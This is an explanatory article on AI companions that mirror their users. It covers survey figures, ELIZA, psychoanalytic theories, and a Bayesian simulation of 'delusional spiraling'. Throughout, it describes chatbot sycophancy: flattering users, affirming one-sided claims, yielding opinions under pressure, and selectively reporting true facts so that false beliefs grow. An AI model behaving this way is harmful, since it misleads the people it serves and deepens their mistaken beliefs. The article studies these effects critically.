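# The psychological effects of AI companions that mirror their users

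## What it means for an AI companion to mirror its user

AI companions are chatbots and social robots that people use for company or personal support. Some companies sell products for this purpose, such as Replika, and many people use general assistants like ChatGPT in the same way. These systems mirror their users, which means they build much of their output from what the user has typed and repeat the user's phrasing, mood, opinions and self-image in their replies. Writers on the subject disagree about whether mirroring brings people closer to others or leaves them more withdrawn into themselves.

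Those who expect harm tend to speak of projection and alienation. Projection means attributing one's own feelings, wishes or meanings to something else and experiencing them as if they were its own. Alienation is a failed relation to oneself, to others or to the world, in which nothing responds independently. It differs from being alone, since a person could talk to a chatbot all day and still be alienated if nothing in the conversation came from outside themselves. Those who expect benefit speak of rapport, which means feeling at ease and in tune with a conversation partner, and of feeling understood, which researchers measure by asking people how well a partner grasps and cares about what they mean. Both expectations draw on psychoanalytic and sociological theories, and the same testimony can support either one. For example, a respondent quoted in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's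 *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) wrote that AI "has learned me", which could mean that it understands the respondent or that it reflects them very well.

### How many people use AI for company or support

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support or companionship depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a February 2026 survey, 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% said they used them for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). About one in five adults under 30 reported getting emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

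A broader measure gives a much larger number. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) says that 27% of US adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with AI. These include confiding in a chatbot, asking it for advice on important life issues and rehearsing a difficult encounter with it. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, then surveyed 1,000 such users in May 2026, with a margin of error of 3.68 points. Of these, 31% called their chatbot a friend and another 15% said the relationship was "more complicated" than that, the Imagining the Digital Future Center reports. Teenagers seem to use AI companions more than adults do, though the figures for teenagers are older. The charity Common Sense Media surveyed over 1,000 of them in April and May 2025 and found that more than 70% had used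 AI companions and a third had used them for friendship or romantic conversation, according to The Express Tribune's *One-third of teens reportedly use AI for friendship or romantic chat* (2025).

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 69% of US adults think AI will weaken bonds between people (33% "a lot" and 36% "somewhat"). Adults under 30 rely on chatbots more than any other age group, yet 49% of them told Pew Research Center (2026) that chatbots hurt people who use them as support for loneliness. These are opinions, mostly about effects on other people, so they don't measure actual harm.

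### Four things a system can mirror

If a user types, "My sister didn't answer my text. She has always despised me," a chatbot could mirror the message in at least four ways.

| What the reply mirrors | A possible reply | What happens to the claim about the sister |
|---|---|---|
| Style | "Could be nothing. People miss texts. Try her again tonight." | The reply copies the short, flat sentences and disputes the claim |
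| Feeling | "That sounds really painful." | The reply names the hurt and leaves the claim open |
| Viewpoint | "What is it like to have a sister who despises you?" | The reply takes the claim for granted without endorsing it |
| Self-image | "You keep reaching out to her. You're a loyal person and you deserve better." | The reply casts the user as the wronged party and praises him for it |

The user's message contains one fact, that his sister didn't answer a text, and one interpretation, that this shows lifelong contempt. The chatbot knows the sister only through the user's account. Style mirroring is compatible with any view of the matter, including flat disagreement. Emotional mirroring assumes only that the user is hurt, which he is in a good position to know. The viewpoint reply is harder to notice. It doesn't tell the user that he is right, but he can answer its question only by continuing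 to talk as if he were. Self-image mirroring goes furthest, because the chatbot judges the quarrel after hearing only one side. It is a form of affirmation, which means telling users that their views, actions or self-image are right or good.

Real replies usually combine these four behaviors. A single reply can copy the user's lower-case typing, name his sadness, accept his version of events and compliment him, so an experimenter who finds that users liked the reply will not know which of these they liked.

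### When mirroring becomes sycophancy

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, treat sycophancy as excessive mirroring and distinguish two forms, which can occur in the same reply. In agreement sycophancy, a model excessively mirrors the user's positive self-image by being too agreeable or flattering. In perspective sycophancy, it excessively mirrors the user's viewpoint, for instance by describing a news story from a liberal or conservative perspective to match the user's politics, without saying that those politics are correct.

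Jain and colleagues concede that the point at which perspective mirroring becomes excessive is a normative question. A workable standard is that a reply is sycophantic when it mirrors or affirms a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. By that standard, the viewpoint reply in the table might be fair or sycophantic, depending on the sister's history and circumstances. If she has sent years of contemptuous messages, the question is reasonable. If she is usually affectionate and was in a meeting, the same question reinforces a mistake. Nobody can settle this by reading the reply alone, so sycophantic replies are hard to count.

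Personalisation means fitting a system's behaviour to a particular user, which need not involve mirroring that user. A companion that had stored the sister's work schedule from an earlier conversation might reply, "Isn't she on night shifts this week?" That reply is highly personalised, but it contradicts the user. A program can also mirror someone about whom it has stored nothing. In practice, personalisation and mirroring tend to occur together, since a system needs some information about a user's politics before it can echo them. Jain and colleagues also found that access to a user's history often makes models more sycophantic.

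People arguing about where to draw the line also confuse two senses of safety. The first is felt safety, which is being able to speak without fear of judgment. A respondent quoted by the Imagining the Digital Future Center described it when explaining why they tell AI things they don't tell other people: "It feels easier to ask questions without feeling judged." The second is protection from psychological harm. Felt safety often helps protect people, because those who fear judgment hide their troubles and get no help with them. But the two can conflict, as when the user whose sister hasn't answered his text says he is about to cut her off for good. Protecting him may mean telling him that an unanswered text is weak evidence, and that may make him feel judged.

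### Mirroring between people

People mirror one another all the time, in body language and speech and also in values, desires and fears. The best-known laboratory evidence comes from *The Chameleon Effect* (1999), by Tanya Chartrand and John Bargh. They had volunteers discuss photographs with a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. Volunteers rubbed their faces more when the partner kept rubbing hers, and jiggled a foot when the partner did. In a second experiment, the partner discreetly imitated the posture and mannerisms of some volunteers but not others. The imitated volunteers liked the partner more and rated the conversation as smoother. Since the experimenters controlled who was imitated, this is fairly good evidence that mimicry produces some rapport, at least between strangers over a few minutes.

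For language, psychologists use a measure called language style matching. It ignores topics and counts function words such as pronouns, articles and prepositions. For each category, if one speaker uses it in a percent of words and the other in b percent, the score is

1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

and the researcher averages the scores across categories. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If pronouns make up 12% of one person's words and 8% of the other's, the pronoun score is 1 − 4/20, or 0.8. Molly Ireland and colleagues reported in 2011 that speed daters with higher scores were likelier to want to meet again, and that couples whose instant messages matched more closely were likelier to be together three months later. But this is correlation, and the earlier work of Kate Niederhoffer and James Pennebaker (2002) is a caution against reading matching as warmth. They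 found that it bore no relation to how people rated the quality of their conversations, and suggested that it tracks engagement. Two people in a furious argument are also paying close attention to each other.

Therapists mirror clients deliberately in reflective listening, a technique associated with the American psychologist Carl Rogers. The therapist restates what a client has said, including the feeling in it, and waits for the client to confirm or correct the restatement. A Rogerian might answer the message about the sister with "You're hurt, and to you it feels like one more sign that she has no regard for you." The words "to you it feels like" attribute the view to the client, whereas the viewpoint reply in the table adopts that view without saying so. The restatement is also a guess that may be wrong. A client who replies "no, I'm not hurt, I'm furious" has taught the therapist something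 and may have learned something too. Rogers came to dislike the word "reflection" and preferred to say that he was testing his understanding.

### ELIZA

The first famous program to mirror its users imitated this technique. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built ELIZA, a program that people conversed with through a typewriter. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained how it worked so that it would no longer seem magical. The program ran on interchangeable scripts, and one called DOCTOR produced the replies of a Rogerian therapist. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because the program then needed almost no information about the world. When a psychiatrist hears about a boat ride and says "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes the psychiatrist knows what boats are and has some purpose in asking.

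It worked roughly as follows.

1. The program scanned the typed sentence from left to right for keywords, each of which had a rank, and swapped pronouns on the way ("my" became "your").
2. If it reached a comma or full stop after finding a keyword, it deleted everything that followed.
3. It took the highest-ranking keyword and tried that keyword's patterns in order until one fitted, which cut the sentence into numbered pieces.
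4. It dropped one or more of those pieces into a ready-made template, or printed a stock phrase, and moved on to a different template the next time the same pattern fitted.

Weizenbaum's example is "It seems that you hate me". The program uses the pattern "anything, *you*, anything, *me*" to split this into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". It discards the first piece, changes "you" to "I" and "me" to "you", and adds the stock phrase "What makes you think" to the front, producing "What makes you think I hate you". It copies "hate" unchanged, as it would any other verb.

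The script in the appendix to Weizenbaum's 1966 paper lets a reader work out how ELIZA would answer the message about the sister. "My" is a keyword, and the script tags "sister" as a family word, so the first reply is "Tell me more about your family". Later uses of the same pattern would give "Who else in your family didn't answer your text" and "What else comes to mind when you think of your sister". The program ignores the second, more painful sentence because it deletes everything after a full stop once it has found a keyword. If the user typed only "She has always despised me", the keyword would be "always", and the possible replies would include "Can you think of a specific example" and "Really, always". These mildly challenge the claim in the message that most needs challenging. Weizenbaum included them because people who speak in universals usually have a particular event in mind.

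DOCTOR mostly mirrored the user's viewpoint, by returning their own statements, and occasionally their feelings ("I am sorry to hear you are depressed"). It did not mirror their style or self-image. Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that the program was not human. He thought users largely created this impression themselves by crediting the program with background knowledge and insight, which maintained their sense of being heard. The published sample dialogue reads smoothly, but Weizenbaum pointed out in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967) that every machine line except the last responds only to the line just before it, so readers supply the continuity.

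The same paper contains the story that made ELIZA famous. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him develop the program and knew it was a machine, asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" In a 1976 book, quoted in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), he wrote that brief exposure to a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Others gave the name "ELIZA effect" to people's tendency to read far more understanding into a computer's words than the program warrants. The sociologist Sherry Turkle described it as projection, in which users attribute their own complexity to an object that has none.

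This evidence is weak because it consists of anecdotes from one laboratory. Weizenbaum told first-time users to imagine a problem and pretend to be talking to a psychiatrist, so some of what looked like belief may have been acting. Drafts in the MIT archives also indicate that the sample dialogue was edited somewhat before publication. The secretary may have felt understood, or she may not have wanted her employer to read what she typed. "Delusional" is a strong word for either reaction. The story does show that someone can know she is typing to a machine and still want the conversation to be private.

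Weizenbaum objected that DOCTOR kept a conversation going by concealing its misunderstandings. He wanted later programs to expose theirs, and by 1967 he had a version that asked users to confirm its assumptions before it calculated the area of a ball. He also imagined an ELIZA that would build a model of a user's beliefs and use it to detect contradictions and rationalisations, and he expected that conversations with it "would often turn into arguments".

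## Theories that predict alienation and theories that predict rapport

Weizenbaum's hope for a program that would argue with its users assumes that people need some resistance from whoever they talk to. Psychoanalysts of the same period gave reasons to think so, based on how children acquire a sense of self. They wrote about parents and patients, so any prediction about chatbots extends their theories.

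### Mirroring in childhood

Heinz Kohut founded self psychology, a school of psychoanalysis that traces some patients' troubles to a weak sense of self. *The Disorders of the Self and their Treatment* (Kohut and Wolf, 1978) argues that a child first needs mirroring, which means a parent who responds with obvious pleasure to his displays of vigour and greatness. The self then grows through small failures of mirroring, called "optimal frustrations". For example, a mother delights in her son's showing off, and a minute later, when he has become anxious and overexcited, she calms him by being realistic about what he can do. Through many such moments, the child gradually takes over the parent's job of keeping up his self-esteem.

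Adults who missed out on this may keep looking for it. "Mirror-hungry" people seek admiration, but even sincere approval satisfies few of them for long. "Alter-ego" personalities need a companion who shares their opinions and values, and they drift away when they discover that the companion is a different person. Kohut and Wolf consider both types variants of normal personality. If they are right, an admiring chatbot would suit mirror-hungry people well and soothe them for a while, but their need for admiration would remain as strong as before. A chatbot could also agree with an alter-ego user indefinitely, so he might never notice the kind of differences that make him drift away from human companions.

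People who demand constant attention weren't always praised too little. Kohut's patient Mr X. demanded it even though his mother had praised him to excess. She had praised whatever kept him dependent on her. One could compare her to a company that profits when users keep chatting, but the comparison rests on the analysis of one man.

The British paediatrician and psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott took a more favourable view of mirroring. In *Mirror-role of Mother and Family in Child Development* (1971), he argued that a baby looking at his mother's face ordinarily sees himself, because her expression responds to him. If her face shows only her own mood, the baby learns to watch it to predict how her mood will change. On this account, a responsive chatbot might benefit a person whose moods nobody notices.

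But Winnicott (1969), in *The Use of an Object*, also described a limit. An "object" in psychoanalysis is a person or thing that someone is attached to. People *relate* to an object when they fill it with their own feelings. They *use* it when they accept that it exists independently, and then they can get something from it that they didn't put there. He thought people move from relating to using in roughly this order:

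1. The person relates to the object as a bundle of projections.
2. He attacks it, in fantasy and sometimes in fact, as when a baby bites or a patient tries to wreck the treatment.
3. The object survives, which means above all that it doesn't retaliate.
4. The person discovers that the object is outside his control, and can now use it.

Winnicott wrote that a patient who never completes these steps can manage only "a kind of self-analysis". Such a patient may enjoy the sessions but "will not fundamentally change".

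A chatbot seems well suited to step 3, since it doesn't hit back or sulk. It doesn't obviously need a mind either, because Winnicott had earlier said that a child's teddy bear must survive both love and hatred. But many chatbots give way. If a user rages at a chatbot's opinion and it apologises and adopts the user's, the program is still running but the independent view has gone. A chatbot that stayed friendly and kept its opinion would come closer to an object the user could use.

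The third developmental theory explains why a parent's sad face doesn't make a sad baby sadder. In *The social biofeedback theory of parental affect-mirroring* (1996), Gergely and Watson proposed that parents "mark" their reflections by exaggerating the expression or mixing it with a smile, which shows that the feeling is the baby's. They compare the process to biofeedback training, in which adults learn to sense a bodily state by watching a signal that follows it. Infants detect that the parent's display depends on what they are doing, and according to *The social construction of the subjective self*, this is how they form representations of emotions they were not at first conscious of.

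In a 2002 book, Peter Fonagy, György Gergely and two colleagues described two ways a mother's mirroring can fail. If she doesn't mark her display and looks truly frightened, her frightened baby sees fear in the world as well as feeling it, and his distress grows. If she marks her display but gets the emotion wrong, for instance by treating anger as tiredness, the child learns the wrong label for what he feels, and his own feelings may later seem empty or foreign to him.

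Chatbots can make both mistakes. "You sound hurt" assigns the feeling to the user, while "I'm heartbroken too, how could she do this to us?" does not. Chatbots can also fail to mark a belief as the user's. For example, the question "What is it like to have a sister who despises you?" treats the belief as fact. Yirmiya and Fonagy warn of this in *Mentalizing Without a Mind*, their 2025 analysis of chatbots as therapists. They fear a "hallucinatory mirror" that reinforces harmful patterns of thought, and "psychic equivalence", in which people treat their thoughts as facts.

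They also argue that chatbots bypass the cycle of misunderstanding and repair that drives much therapeutic change. One reason is that chatbots converge on the user, though designers could change this. Another is that a chatbot's mistake is a mechanical error, not one mind's failure to understand another. This second reason matters less if correcting someone and then hearing a better version is what helps. A user who types "I'm not hurt, I'm furious" and gets an improved restatement has been through something like a repair.

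### Projection

Theories of projection concern what users read into a companion rather than how it responds to them, and they disagree about whether this does any harm. Jones (2022), in *Projective Anthropomorphism as a Dialogue with Ourselves*, distinguishes several meanings of "projection". For Freud, people project a trait onto others to avoid seeing it in themselves. For Jung, projection can lead to self-knowledge, because people first meet a hidden part of themselves in someone else and may later recognise it as their own. Social psychologists use the word for a bias toward assuming that other people are like oneself. Jones cites a review by Roy Baumeister and colleagues that found good evidence for this bias and little for Freud's defence. So even if users project onto chatbots, they are not necessarily avoiding something in themselves.

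Jones's own concept, projective anthropomorphism, is an unconscious bias towards expecting humanlike characteristics in robots. Myths, films and news pictures spread it. She compares it to a drawing test in which humanity was asked to draw a human and drew an automaton. Her theory, which is about a whole culture, predicts that people will bring a ready-made story about artificial friends to their first conversation with one, but it predicts little about how mirroring affects them afterwards.

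Sherry Turkle applied projection to the individual user, calling robots "Rorschachs" after the inkblots in which patients see their own concerns. Jones objects that an inkblot is neutral, whereas a robot has a definite appearance and responds to what people do. The objection is stronger for a chatbot, which can write several paragraphs back. Turkle's later argument, in *Alone Together* (2011), doesn't depend on the inkblot comparison. She thought machines offer companionship without the demands of friendship, and predicted that people who get used to this will find friends too demanding.

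*Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* (2025) describes how such a habit might build up. An emotionally vulnerable user projects a need onto a chatbot, the chatbot responds, and the response strengthens what the user expects next time. The review calls this "emotional looping" and predicts that it will most affect insecurely attached people, who fear abandonment or avoid closeness. The proposal is conceptual, and the evidence on attachment is mixed. Yirmiya and Fonagy cite one study in which anxiously attached people were keener on chatbot counselling and another in which they trusted AI less.

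The philosopher Shannon Vallor uses "mirror" differently. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), she argues that AI systems reflect humanity's recorded past, especially its dominant voices, and that people mistake this reflection for a mind. She worries that people will let old patterns determine the future. A chatbot that contradicts its user by repeating what most other people have written could still be a mirror in her sense.

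### Resonance and echo

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa has the most developed account of the opposite of alienation, which he calls resonance. In *Resonance* (2016), he describes a relation in which something outside a person affects them, they respond, and the exchange changes them. Nobody can produce this on demand. It also requires two distinct voices, so Rosa denies that resonance means harmony. A person who hears only their own voice is in an echo chamber and is not experiencing resonance, even if they find it moving.

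An agreeable companion that is always available would fail on both counts, since it differs little from the user and responds on demand. *The Hope for Resonance Through Technology* applies the theory to three cases in Japan, including AI companions for *hikikomori*, people who withdraw from social life for long periods. It concludes that the technology becomes a barrier and causes alienation, and it suggests going without it. But companions could be worth having even if they are worse than friends, because a recluse who gives up the chatbot may have no conversation at all. Only comparing similar recluses with and without a chatbot could show which group ends up more withdrawn.

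### Why being understood might help

Carl Rogers argued in 1957 that therapy works when the therapist understands the client's experience accurately, accepts the client without conditions, and is genuine, meaning that what he expresses matches what he feels. The client must also perceive the understanding and acceptance, at least a little. A chatbot could plausibly restate what users say accurately enough that they feel understood. Genuineness is harder, because a chatbot that writes "I care about you" may not feel anything.

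Rogers's theory supports mirroring a user's emotions but not affirming their mistakes. People sometimes cite him in defence of agreeable chatbots, but acceptance in his sense doesn't require agreement. A Rogerian therapist accepts a man whose sister didn't text back, including his hurt and anger, without agreeing that she despises him.

Harry Reis, a psychologist who studies close relationships, puts more weight on perception. He uses "perceived partner responsiveness" to mean a person's belief that their partner understands, values and cares about them. In the model he published with Phillip Shaver in 1988, one person discloses something, the other responds, and closeness depends on how the first person interprets the response. Applied to chatbots, the model predicts that users will feel rapport to the extent that they can believe the chatbot understands and cares about them, and that rapport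 will suffer when something reminds them that they are talking to a program.

Yirmiya and Fonagy hold that people are normally wary of revising their view of the world, but become willing to learn from someone who seems to grasp their personal story. They call this willingness "epistemic trust". They doubt that a machine can fully earn it, but they also warn that artificial understanding may make some people, particularly survivors of trauma, too credulous. Rapport could therefore lead to harm, because if a chatbot's emotional mirroring makes users more receptive, they will also be more receptive to its errors.

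A companion might also help as a cognitive mirror. Under Andy Clark and David Chalmers's "extended mind" thesis (1998), a notebook can be part of someone's memory, and a chatbot could similarly be part of how someone reflects. When a user sees her own complaints repeated by something that feels partly like another person, she may judge them as she would a stranger's. What she learns may then make her easier to talk to. This is a version of what researchers call the stimulation hypothesis, which holds that technology leads to more contact with people. The rival displacement hypothesis holds that technology replaces that contact.

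Feminist theory offers arguments for both alienation and rapport. Donna Haraway's *The Companion Species Manifesto* (2003) uses the phrase "significant otherness" for bonds between people and dogs, which change both partners although neither fully understands the other. A reader could extend this to chatbots and ask why a significant other must be human or resemble its companion. But Haraway insisted that dogs are not projections and do not exist to carry out anyone's intention, whereas a commercial chatbot is built to carry out a company's. Jessica Benjamin, a feminist psychoanalyst who drew on Hegel, argued that recognition satisfies us only when it comes from someone we recognise as independent. Her argument implies that users should get little satisfaction from the admiration of a companion whose personality they can rewrite in a settings menu.

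### Is a language model's reply an echo?

ELIZA came close to echoing its users because it had only their words and its templates to work with. A language model also draws on text by millions of people, and Yirmiya and Fonagy describe talking to one as an encounter with "the synthesis of countless subjectivities". If a user complains about his sister and the chatbot mentions that phones run out of battery, it has added an idea that didn't come from him.

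New material doesn't guarantee an independent judgment, however. Suppose a chatbot gives a verdict *v* on the quarrel, based on the facts *f* that the user reports and the opinion *o* that he expresses. The verdict is a pure echo if

v(f, o) = o for every f

and it is independent of his opinion if changing *o* while holding *f* fixed makes no difference. A researcher can test this by giving a model the same facts from two users, one who thinks the sister is contemptuous and one who thinks she is busy. If the model agrees with both, its verdict says nothing about the sister.

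Such a model might still write fluently about how contempt appears in small neglects and how sibling rivalry lasts into middle age. The user supplied none of these ideas, but they all support what he already believed. In that respect the reply is worse than ELIZA's "Can you think of a specific example", which added no ideas, but might have made him think. For theories of alienation, the source of the words matters less than whether the model could have disagreed with the user.

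The chatbot may have no standpoint of its own and nothing at stake, as some theorists would still object, but a novel has nothing at stake either, and readers do change their minds because of novels. Rosa himself counts art among the things that can resonate. An agreeable chatbot differs from a novel in that it adapts to its user, while a novel's ending stays the same even if the reader dislikes it.

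### Can a contented user be alienated?

Marx saw alienation as a condition of workers' lives, and even a cheerful worker could be alienated. Rosa similarly sees resonance as a relation between a person and the world, not just a feeling. On this view, a user who adores his companion may be alienated without knowing it.

If a theory allows that people can be alienated without feeling it, no amount of reported happiness can count against the theory, and the theorist can overrule people about their own lives. Requiring that people feel alienated avoids this, but then the word adds little to "lonely" or "empty", which questionnaires already cover. It would also imply that an agreeable companion does not alienate users who are satisfied with it, when critics object precisely that it satisfies them.

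Alienation can have visible signs that don't depend on the user's mood. Researchers could use tasks and reports from people who know the user to check whether he ever changes his mind after a conversation, whether he can describe a quarrel as the other person would, and whether his friends find him less able to tolerate disagreement than he was a year ago. A happy user who did well on all of these measures would be hard to describe as alienated, but a steady decline would be some evidence of alienation even if he had no complaints.

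### From infants to adults

Winnicott said that learning what a baby sees requires drawing on experience with psychoanalytic patients, and Kohut and Wolf reconstructed childhood from the analysis of adults. Applying these developmental theories to adult chatbot users therefore partly means applying claims about adults to other adults. The original patients were unusual, though, because their problems were serious enough for psychoanalysis.

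Some evidence from infants supports the theory of marked mirroring. In 1985 Lorraine Bahrick and John Watson showed five-month-olds a live video of their own kicking legs beside a video that didn't match their movements, and the babies looked longer at the second. Gergely and Watson later proposed that from about three months infants become less interested in perfect matches to their movements, which come from their own bodies, and more interested in close but imperfect ones, which usually come from other people. The findings suggest that babies, at least, lose interest in a companion that mirrors them too exactly.

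These theories describe infants, who are still forming a self and depend on a few faces to do it, whereas adult users already have a self, as well as colleagues, relatives and memories that can contradict the chatbot. Winnicott expected children to depend less and less on seeing themselves reflected in other people's faces, though he thought families went on benefiting from it. There is therefore little support for the claim that a mirroring chatbot would damage the structure of the self in most adults. The theories better support a weaker claim about adults, that people who get constant agreement have fewer chances to practise coping without it. This should matter most for young users and for people with few other relationships.

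### Perceived support and psychological change

Mahat-Shamir, Payes and Kagan (2026), in *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change*, use several of these ideas to argue that chatbots provide a different kind of help from psychotherapy. They distinguish three things that chatbot studies may confuse. Perceived support is the experience of being heard or validated. Symptom regulation is a short-term change, such as a drop in anxiety. Psychological change is a lasting shift in how people experience themselves and others.

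Mahat-Shamir and colleagues attribute the benefits of chatbots mainly to "structured mirroring". In their example, a user is overwhelmed by her mother's decline. The chatbot names the pain, organises it into concern for the mother and fear about what the decline means for the user, and asks which part she would like to explore. This may calm her and make her thoughts more coherent, but they argue that the chatbot stays within her existing story. They contrast this mirroring with what the Russian critic Mikhail Bakhtin called the "surplus of seeing", another person's ability to see what we can't see in ourselves. They also cite the psychoanalyst Thomas Ogden's view that patient and therapist together create a psychological space in which new feelings become possible.

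The best reply is to accept the distinction but dispute which side of it chatbots fall on. In the example, the chatbot inferred that the user feared for herself, though she never mentioned it. Inferring something a person hasn't noticed looks like a small surplus of seeing. The evidence that lasting change needs a second subject comes from theories of therapy, and the paper includes no comparison showing that people change less without one. Winnicott described psychotherapy as "a long-term giving the patient back what the patient brings". If he was right, mirroring is a large part of what human therapists do, and feeling understood may be how change begins.

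Winnicott's own practice weakens this use of his work. A patient who had found his photograph on a book cover asked for a larger copy so that she could see the lines in his face. She thought she wanted a portrait of a man who had helped her. Winnicott sent it and told her that his lined face resembled the rigid faces of her mother and her childhood nurse. He had told her something she had not said herself, and it flattered neither of them. A chatbot might make a similar connection if it had enough of her history, but one trained mainly to please would be less likely to.

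Mahat-Shamir and colleagues concede that human therapy often fails to transform people, that perceived support may sometimes lead to deeper change, and that it is an open question whether chatbots can produce such change. Their distinction is a sound warning about measurement, because a higher score for feeling heard doesn't establish that someone's relationships have improved. Their claim about what chatbots can't do is still a hypothesis, and testing it would require following people's relationships and self-understanding over a long period, with human therapy as a comparison.

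### Predictions and tests

Some of the theories apply to chatbots more directly than others, but each implies something researchers could measure. Most of the tests below need a comparison group, because lonely people may both seek out AI companions and have deteriorating friendships.

| Theory | Prediction about a mirroring chatbot | Measurement that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal frustration (Kohut and Wolf) | Constant admiration soothes briefly and leaves the need for it unchanged | After months of use, people seek less reassurance from the chatbot and from others |
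| Use of an object (Winnicott) | Users change little if the chatbot gives way when attacked | They change as much as users of a friendly chatbot that keeps its view |
| Marked mirroring (Gergely and Watson) | "You sound hurt" calms users more than "I'm heartbroken too" | Both replies have the same effect on distress |
| Projective anthropomorphism (Jones) | Cultural images of robots shape users' expectations in advance | People raised on very different robot stories expect the same things |
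| Emotional looping (*Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships*) | Expectations rise with repeated use, most of all in insecurely attached users | Expectations stay flat, or rise equally in secure users |
| Companionship without demands (Turkle) | Users become less patient with friends | Their patience holds steady or grows, compared with non-users |
| The AI mirror (Vallor) | Replies pull users towards views that dominate the training text | Users' opinions remain as varied as before |
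| Resonance (Rosa) | An agreeable companion leaves users unchanged and less responsive to the world | Users change their minds after conversations, and people close to them find them more responsive |
| Accurate empathy (Rogers) | Accurate restatements help even without agreement | Inaccurate restatements help just as much |
| Perceived responsiveness (Reis) | Closeness depends on believing that the chatbot understands and cares | Closeness stays the same when that belief is weakened |
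| Epistemic trust (Yirmiya and Fonagy) | Users who feel understood accept more of what follows, including errors | Feeling understood has no effect on what they accept |
| Cognitive mirror | Users gain insight and talk more openly with people | They gain no more insight than diary writers, or withdraw from people |
| Recognition (Benjamin) | Admiration from a controllable companion doesn't satisfy | Users who can edit its personality value its admiration as much as those who can't |
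| Structured mirroring (Mahat-Shamir and colleagues) | Symptoms ease without lasting change in self or relationships | Long follow-ups find lasting change similar to that from human therapy |

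## Mathematical models of a user and an agreeing chatbot

Support groups and newspapers have collected cases of people who became certain of outlandish ideas during long conversations with an agreeable chatbot. These cases can't show whether the agreement caused this, because the people may already have been prone to strange beliefs, and the chatbots also made things up. An experiment that tried to induce delusions in volunteers would be unethical.

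A mathematical model can isolate the effect of a chatbot's agreement. A researcher can assume a user with no bias, no illness and no wish to be flattered, then calculate how the user's beliefs change in conversation with a chatbot that agrees. If the user still grows more and more confident in a belief, agreement alone is enough to cause this, at least in principle. The model can't show how often this happens to real people, because the researcher chose the numbers used in it.

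The usual standard of rationality in this work is Bayes' rule, which fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true) / (chance of the evidence if it is false)

### A rational user who trusts the chatbot

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. She initially gives each answer a 50% probability. In the simulations, vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps.

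1. The user voices an opinion, which the model draws at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70% of such rounds.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it. The chatbot doesn't know the answer either.
3. The chatbot reports on one of the facts. With probability π it gives the sycophantic reply, which is whatever claim would most raise her confidence in the opinion she has just voiced, true or not. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately.
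4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule and goes into the next round with the new belief.

In the basic version, the user is naive: she assumes the chatbot picks every reply honestly and at random. She calculates correctly from this false assumption. The chatbot only validates her latest remark and isn't trying to persuade her of anything. This creates feedback because she is more likely to voice a validated opinion again in step 1.

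Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user becomes at least 99% confident of the falsehood within 100 rounds. With these numbers, each supporting reply multiplies her odds by 1.5, so she reaches 99% once supporting replies outnumber the others by twelve. The term "delusional" is loose here, because a delusion in the ordinary psychiatric sense is a fixed belief that doesn't give way to contrary evidence. The simulated user would give up her belief if she received enough contrary evidence, but too little reaches her.

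The study simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of π, the proportion of replies that are sycophantic, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Spirals were very rare with an honest chatbot. They were significantly more common even when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic, and they occurred in half of the conversations when all replies were. A fully sycophantic chatbot's replies contain no information about vaccines, and the user is equally likely to become certain of the truth or of the falsehood, depending on which opinion she happened to voice early on.

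Part of this effect could come from false claims in general, rather than from agreement. To separate the two, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also caused spirals, but fewer at every level of π above zero, and the difference between the two chatbots is the effect of agreement.

### Truthful chatbots and warned users

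As a possible remedy, Chandra and colleagues restricted the chatbot to true statements, so a sycophantic reply could only choose the more welcome of the two facts. Spirals became less common, but they still increased with π and were significantly more common than in the honest baseline from π = 0.1 upward.

Suppose the user in the model keeps saying that vaccines are dangerous. An honest chatbot would support her in 40% of its replies. A fully sycophantic but truthful one supports her whenever at least one of its two facts supports her claim, which has a probability of 1 − (3/5)², or 64%. Most of its replies then support a false belief, even though they are true. In the quarrel over the unanswered text, a chatbot with access to years of messages could do the same by mentioning every time the sister was curt and leaving out the birthday calls.

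The other remedy is to warn the user. The warned user knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then estimates π and the truth about vaccines together. She spiraled much less often than the naive user, but still significantly more often than the baseline when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Her rate declined from 0.6 upwards because heavy sycophancy is easy to detect. Once she detects it, she discounts the replies and her confidence stays near 50%, so she avoids the false belief but does not learn the truth. Chandra and colleagues cite 2025 tests in which π for leading models was roughly 0.5 to 0.7, around the point where detection begins to help.

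When the remedies were combined, spirals remained rarer than for naive users, but a warned user was at greater risk from a sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth than from one that could make things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that this is because selective truths are harder to detect statistically than fabrications.

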